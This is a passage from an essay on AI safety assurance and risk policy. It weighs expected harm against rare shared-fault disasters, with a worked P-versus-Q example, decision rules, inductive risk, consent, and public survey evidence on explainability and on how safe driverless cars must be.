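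The value of such a plan depends on its tests. The update in the earlier scan example halved the model's total errors but increased its errors on children. It would pass a test of overall accuracy but fail a requirement that accuracy not drop for any listed group, provided that children were listed. Regulators can therefore use these plans to require some of the predictability that users lose when a model changes, while still allowing updates.

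### Machine learning in European aircraft

Aviation regulators give the least weight to good average performance. European rules for large aeroplanes require failures with worse effects to be rarer. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

Suppose that a camera system guides landings more accurately than pilots on average, but once in a million landings it misjudges the runway's position by a wide margin. If that error would cause a crash and each flight lasts an hour, the system fails about a thousand times too often, and its smaller average error cannot make up for this. The designers would need to add an independent system to catch the mistake or give the camera a task in which the mistake does less harm.

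The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted this approach to machine learning in a series of concept papers. The second edition, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Developers are expected to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and provide evidence of how the model performs on new data and how stable its outputs are. The papers are non-binding guidance, but in November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications based on them.

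The guidance assumes that a model stops learning before approval. A company that retrains it must produce new evidence for the new version, a heavy burden for companies used to updating software every few weeks. Waymo's June update shows the purpose of this requirement. The company changed the software, judged the fault repaired and sent the cars back to the freeways, where the repair was next tested around road crews.

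## How to weigh expected harm against rare disaster

A system that is safer than its rivals in an ordinary year could still kill many people at once if every copy shares a fault, like the one that sent seven Waymo cars into closed lanes in a single day. Anyone choosing between such systems has to decide how much weight to give a small chance of disaster.

Suppose a country can use either of two systems for a dangerous job. System P kills 10 people a year in separate accidents. System Q kills 5 people a year in separate accidents, and each year there is also a probability p that a shared fault kills another 2,000. Q's expected deaths per year are

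5 + 2,000p.

At p = 0.2% this comes to 9, one fewer than for P. The two systems are equal at p = 0.25%, and Q is worse at any higher p.

Running Q for 20 years would tell us little about p. If p were 0.2% a year, the fault would occur about once in 500 years, and Q would have a 96% chance of running for 20 years without it. Q would then have killed 100 people where P would have killed 200, so it would look clearly better. But even if p were 0.5%, the chance of 20 years without the fault would still be 90%. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a p of 0.25% would take about 1,200 years without the fault. Running thousands of copies doesn't provide independent trials, because the fault affects all of them together. Engineers have to estimate p from near misses, the records of similar systems and their knowledge of how Q works. Suppose their estimates range from 0.05% to 1%.

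### What three decision rules recommend

Someone who maximises expected value chooses the system with the fewest expected deaths. If she is unsure of p, she averages the possible values, weighting each by how likely it is. If the average is 0.2%, she chooses Q.

Critics object that she is risking 2,000 lives on a guess. She can reply that P's five extra deaths in almost every year are not a guess, and that a society that always minimises expected deaths should lose the fewest people over many decisions. The second argument is weaker when one disaster can outweigh everything else. Q saves five lives in an ordinary year, so it needs 400 ordinary years to make up for one shared fault.

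A more cautious person might minimise the average of the worst outcomes, known in finance as expected shortfall. Suppose he averages deaths over the worst 1% of years. In 1,000 years of Q at p = 0.2%, the worst ten would typically be two years with 2,005 deaths and eight with 5, an average of 405. If P's deaths don't vary from year to year, its average is 10. He therefore chooses P, and would accept Q only if p were below 1 in 40,000.

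One objection is that the 1% is arbitrary. If he looked at the worst 10% of years, he would accept Q at any p below 1 in 4,000. If he looked at all years, the limit would be 1 in 400, the same as under expected value. His caution can also lead to many more deaths. At p = 0.01% he still chooses P, although Q would kill 4.8 fewer people a year in expectation. He can reply that stating a percentage makes his caution explicit, so other people can calculate how many extra deaths to expect from it and argue for a different figure.

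Someone who prepares for the worst plausible p uses the top of the engineers' range. At 1%, Q's expected deaths are 25, so she chooses P. She would accept Q only if the whole range were below 0.25%.

This lets the most pessimistic engineer decide, even with little evidence. It is also unfair to Q if she ignores the possibility that P has a shared fault too. If P could plausibly have the same fault with the same 1% probability, its worst-case figure would be 30 and she should choose Q. She can best answer these objections by examining both systems equally and demanding evidence for every estimate. Q's makers then have a strong reason to investigate, because they can win her approval by showing that p is at most 0.2%.

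The table shows the three choices, with Q's score under each rule in brackets. P scores 10 throughout.

| Aim | p known to be 0.01% | p known to be 0.2% | Best estimate 0.2%, range 0.05% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | Q (5.2) | Q (9) | Q (9) |
| Lowest average in the worst 1% of years | P (25) | P (405) | P (405) |
| Fewest expected deaths at the worst plausible p | Q (5.2) | Q (9) | P (25) |

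Varshney's formula for robust training compares each option with the best available one, which leads to another rule, minimising the largest shortfall. Suppose p is between 0.05% and 0.4%. At 0.4%, Q's expected deaths are 13 a year, 3 more than P's, so someone who considers only the worst plausible p chooses P. At 0.05%, P's expected deaths are 4 a year more than Q's. Someone who minimises the largest shortfall therefore chooses Q, because it is at most 3 deaths a year worse than P, while P could be 4 worse than Q.

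Finding out more may be better than applying any of these rules immediately. Suppose p is either 0.05% or 1%, with a 16% chance of the higher value, which gives an average of about 0.2%. If a study could reveal the true value, the country would use Q if p were 0.05%, with 6 expected deaths a year, and P if it were 1%, with 10. The average would be 6.6 deaths a year, compared with 9 for using Q without the study. Keeping P for a year while the study runs would mean one more expected death than switching to Q now, but the study would then save 2.4 lives a year on average. Since test runs cannot reveal p, engineers would have to study how Q works, which is easier if they can read its workings or prove things about it. Assurance can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about the average number of deaths.

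### Whether one disaster is worse than many accidents

The expected-value rule treats 2,000 deaths in one disaster as being as bad as 2,000 separate deaths. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call people *catastrophe averse* if, for the same expected number of deaths, they prefer the deaths to be less bunched together. Suppose Q's makers ran half the copies on separately written software, so that each half had its own probability p of a fault killing 1,000. Expected deaths would stay the same, but 2,000 deaths in one year would become extremely unlikely. A catastrophe-averse government would pay for the second version, but one that counted only expected deaths would not.

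Examples support both attitudes toward rare disaster. The American president and vice president fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective. Each person has the same chance of survival however the family splits up, but flying together makes it very unlikely that anyone will be left to grieve for the others.

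Avoiding catastrophe can also conflict with sharing risk fairly. If two people each face an independent 10% risk of death, there is a 1% chance that both die. Giving one of them a 20% risk and the other none keeps expected deaths the same and makes it impossible for both to die, but few people would call it fair.

Surveys provide little evidence that the public is especially averse to large accidents. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 point towards accepting catastrophe, three towards avoiding it and three are mixed. In one study, researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought so, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

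According to an estimate from an experiment on road accidents, people treat an accident with d deaths as if its badness were d to the power 0.84. By that formula, 2,000 deaths at once are as bad as about 590 separate deaths, and Q is better than P for any p below 0.84%. With an exponent of 1.2, which expresses aversion to catastrophe, 2,000 deaths at once are as bad as about 9,100 separate deaths, and Q is better only for p below 0.055%. The experiment concerned far smaller accidents, so these figures only illustrate how much the comparison depends on the exponent.

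The answers may also reflect people's difficulty in feeling the difference between 1,000 deaths and 2,000. Wording affects choices too. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a hypothetical disease threatened 600 people. When the options were worded in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were worded in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

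*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) rejects every formula that measures an accident's impact only by the number of deaths. It argues that accidents also signal future trouble, so one that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it makes later accidents seem more likely or more serious. This argument applies well to systems that share software, because a fault in one copy is evidence about all the others. Someone who maximises expected value can accept the argument by counting those later consequences too.

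Some European regulators build aversion to catastrophe into their rules by requiring larger accidents to be rarer. Suppose they allow accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100 years. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, they would allow an accident with 2,000 deaths once in 20,000 years. If it falls with the square of that number, they would allow one once in 4 million years. Q fails both tests at p = 0.2%. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis. The example supports their objection, because a regulator could reject Q without considering how many people P kills.

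### Deciding how much evidence is enough

A 1953 argument by the philosopher Richard Rudner implies that engineers cannot report whether Q is safe and leave such judgements entirely to politicians. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

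The P and Q example shows how this works. Suppose again that p is either 0.05% or 1%. Wrongly rejecting Q costs 4 expected lives a year, because P kills 10 people where Q would have killed 6. Wrongly accepting Q costs 15, because it kills 25 where P would have killed 10. Accepting Q therefore minimises expected deaths if the probability of the higher value is below

4 / (4 + 15) = 21%.

Now suppose someone thinks each death in a disaster is twice as bad as a separate death. The harm from wrongly rejecting Q falls to 3 units and the harm from wrongly accepting it rises to 35, so the limit falls to about 8%. If the probability is 16% on the evidence, two engineers who agree about all the evidence can still disagree about whether it is enough.

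Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report a probability and let others act on it, without accepting or rejecting any hypothesis themselves. In this example, engineers would report the 16% and leave the limit to the government. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability is itself accepting a hypothesis.

Heather Douglas has since strengthened that answer by looking at decisions scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In her best-known example, pathologists read the same slides of rat livers from a study of the chemical dioxin and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling the doubtful slides cancerous raises more false alarms but misses fewer real dangers than calling them harmless. Engineers estimating p face similar choices when they decide whether an odd log entry was a near miss or whether a simulation was realistic enough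 to count.

Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to serve as evidence. An engineer may insist on more tests because 2,000 lives are at stake, but may not report a low p because the company needs the sale. Engineers can make the judgement easier to check by reporting how their estimate changes if they classify the doubtful cases differently.

### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

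Suppose a million people share the risks of either system equally. Moving from P to Q at p = 0.2% cuts each person's yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 9 in a million, so everyone has a reason to agree. Now suppose the shared fault endangers only the 100,000 people in one district. Their risk rises to 45 in a million, while everyone else's falls to 5. Total expected deaths are still 9, but the move now makes most people safer by putting the district in more danger. Koopman's rule against substantially raising the danger to any identifiable group would exclude Q here, even though Q lowers expected deaths by one a year.

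The district's residents might accept Q in return for compensation or better protection. Consent can justify a risk that would otherwise be unfair. It is easier to get from a patient, who can turn down Hinton's black-box surgeon, than from pedestrians, who have no choice about the cars on the street. Consent also requires information. A company cannot warn people about a fault it has not found, but it can tell them that its engineers put the chance of a disaster between 0.05% and 1%.

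A strict requirement that everyone consent to a risk would also rule out human driving, because pedestrians never agreed to its dangers. When one choice covers everybody, a realistic substitute for unanimous consent is for an accountable government to decide openly and give the people who would bear the most risk a real say.

The choice also depends on whether deaths from delay count as much as deaths from release. If officials keep P while Q is ready, five more people die in most years. An expected-value maximiser counts those deaths like any others. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and they judge harm from products meant to protect them especially harshly. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff on this *betrayal aversion*. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance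 of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If both kinds of failure are equally serious, they accepted almost twice the risk to avoid being harmed by the vaccine itself.

The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it gives a developer some reason to wait before releasing Q. It gives a regulator less reason to forbid Q, because a ban stops other people from using it rather than merely failing to help them. A better argument for delay is that it allows time to gather information, as in the one-year study above, but this applies only while waiting would still produce new information.

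### Accuracy as the price of fairness

Some people would give up accuracy for fairness, even if it made nobody safer. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) mostly agree with London. They oppose requiring an explanation for every black box in medicine, and for tasks such as detecting irregular heartbeats they would use the black box if it is more accurate. They make an exception for systems that decide who gets scarce treatment, such as a model that ranks patients by predicted kidney damage when a hospital has too few dialysis machines. Here they think an interpretable model with rules fixed in advance may be better even if it is less accurate, and they call the lost accuracy "the price we pay for procedural fairness".

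Using a published rule instead of a black box could lead to more deaths. Suppose 100 machines would save 92 patients if a black box allocated them and 89 if a published rule did. Under the published rule, the families of the three additional patients who died could fairly ask what they gained from a better procedure. One answer is that a published rule lets patients spot mistakes in their own cases and lets outsiders check whether the hospital treats some groups worse. But this makes fairness partly a way of preventing errors, and a hospital could test whether it prevents enough harm to offset three deaths.

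Another answer is that people who are denied a scarce resource are owed reasons they can examine, whether or not those reasons change the result. Someone who believes this should still say how many lives they would give up to provide those reasons. The view is easier to defend when the black box is only slightly more accurate, or when its accuracy comes from predicting who has been well treated in the past.

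### What jurors and survey respondents choose

Members of the public seem to disagree with Babic and colleagues about scarce treatment. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 people who spent five days hearing experts and debating. The jurors chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than human experts but gave full explanations of its decisions. System B was as accurate as the experts and gave partial explanations. System C was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanations.

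| Use | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Dealing with offenders | 42% | 36% | 22% |

Donor kidneys are as scarce as dialysis machines, yet almost all the jurors preferred the unexplained system. Some said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". They thought an accurate match was fair in itself and wasted fewer organs. However, one juror raised the problem of biased data, since hospitals know little about how a transplant would have worked in patients they considered too ill to receive one.

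The jurors had different reasons in the other two cases. In the hiring case, they doubted that any job has a single best applicant, so they cared less about accuracy and wanted rejected applicants to learn something useful. In the criminal justice case, they wanted offenders to hear reasons that might help them change, and many doubted that a computer could judge who would reoffend.

Part of the contrast may come from the study's design. The witnesses in the health cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity, while those in the other cases were recruiters and criminal justice experts, with no rejected applicants or defendants. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, not to match real systems.

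Larger surveys show a similar preference for accuracy. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,475 people in the United States and Britain across seven studies. Participants considered it important to be able to understand an AI's decisions, especially when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. But when they had to trade understanding against accuracy, they preferred accuracy on average, and slightly more strongly in those same conditions.

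That result is weak evidence about whether people would accept small sacrifices. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but not explainable and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". Nobody would want a medical system that was not at all accurate. The pneumonia team was deciding about a gap of a few points, so a person could lean towards accuracy on the slider and still agree with the team's decision.

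A Danish survey seems to contradict these findings. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 people to choose repeatedly between hospital AI systems that differed in six ways, then calculated how much each feature influenced the choices. A doctor's responsibility for the final decision accounted for 46.8% of the weight, explanation for 27.3%, testing for discrimination for 14.8% and performance for only 6.6%.

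The weights that survey respondents give depend on the options they are offered. Every system in the Danish survey performed at least as well as a doctor, so nobody had to accept worse care than a doctor's to get an explanation. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including a system that performed worse than a doctor would probably have raised the weight respondents gave to performance.

An American survey supports that explanation. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to choose between visits in which an AI examined a rash. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points and FDA approval added 11.1. Going from a general practitioner's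 level to better than a specialist, which is closer to the range in the Danish survey, added 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence did. People in both countries apparently want an AI to be at least as good as an ordinary doctor, and beyond that they care more about having a human involved than about further improvements in the AI.

Patients may also differ from the general public. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a survey of dermatology patients in which explanation had 26.6% of the weight and accuracy 20.6%.

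### How safe people want driverless cars to be

People say they want large gains in safety before they will ride in driverless cars. Shariff and colleagues surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies. In the first, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the threshold that supported early release in RAND's model. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) estimated from a survey of 499 people that the cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than today's. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars between five and six times as safe on city streets by that measure, which meets the tolerable level but falls far short of the 100-fold reduction.

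Some of this demand comes from people overrating their own driving. The typical respondent in Shariff's first study believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. Someone who drove that well would be right to refuse a car only 10% safer than average, but most drivers cannot be that far above average. People who learned of this common error from the researchers lowered their opinion of their own driving and accepted less safe human drivers, but they demanded as much from self-driving cars as before, so overconfidence is not the whole explanation. In all three studies, people generally held self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers.

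### What preferences can justify

Preferences are good evidence about whether people will use a system. If only 11% will ride in a slightly safer car, early release saves far fewer lives than a model that assumes steady adoption predicts. Preferences can also help a government choose a trade-off when the facts are clear and the disagreement is about values. The juries are more useful for this than quick surveys because the jurors had time to learn about the choice and hear objections.

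A vote cannot settle factual questions, such as whether p is 0.05% or 1%, or whether a black-box model has learned something like the asthma rule. A preference also justifies little if it reverses when researchers describe the same outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved.

Majority preferences are also a weak reason for imposing a risk on a minority. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that decides welfare claims faster but wrongly rejects more of them. In a representative American sample, people would on average accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. Current benefit claimants were about 6 points less willing, on a 100-point scale, to let AI decide. The gap is modest, but claimants were only a fifth of the sample, so the overall average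 was much closer to the views of non-claimants.

When asked to imagine claimants' position, people who were not claiming benefits overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, even when the British study paid them for accurate answers. British claimants, though, predicted non-claimants' views well. A government that wants to know what the people at risk think therefore needs to ask them directly.

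No one in these AI studies was asked to choose between P and Q. Van der Veer's jurors learned how accurate each system was and had no reason to suspect a hidden fault, so their votes for the unexplained system do not show that they would accept the risk of one. A jury on tail risk would have to hear the engineers' full range of estimates for p, including the reasons for the highest, and see the outcomes described both as deaths and as lives saved. It should include people from the district that a shared fault would hit, and the organisers should report those people's votes separately.
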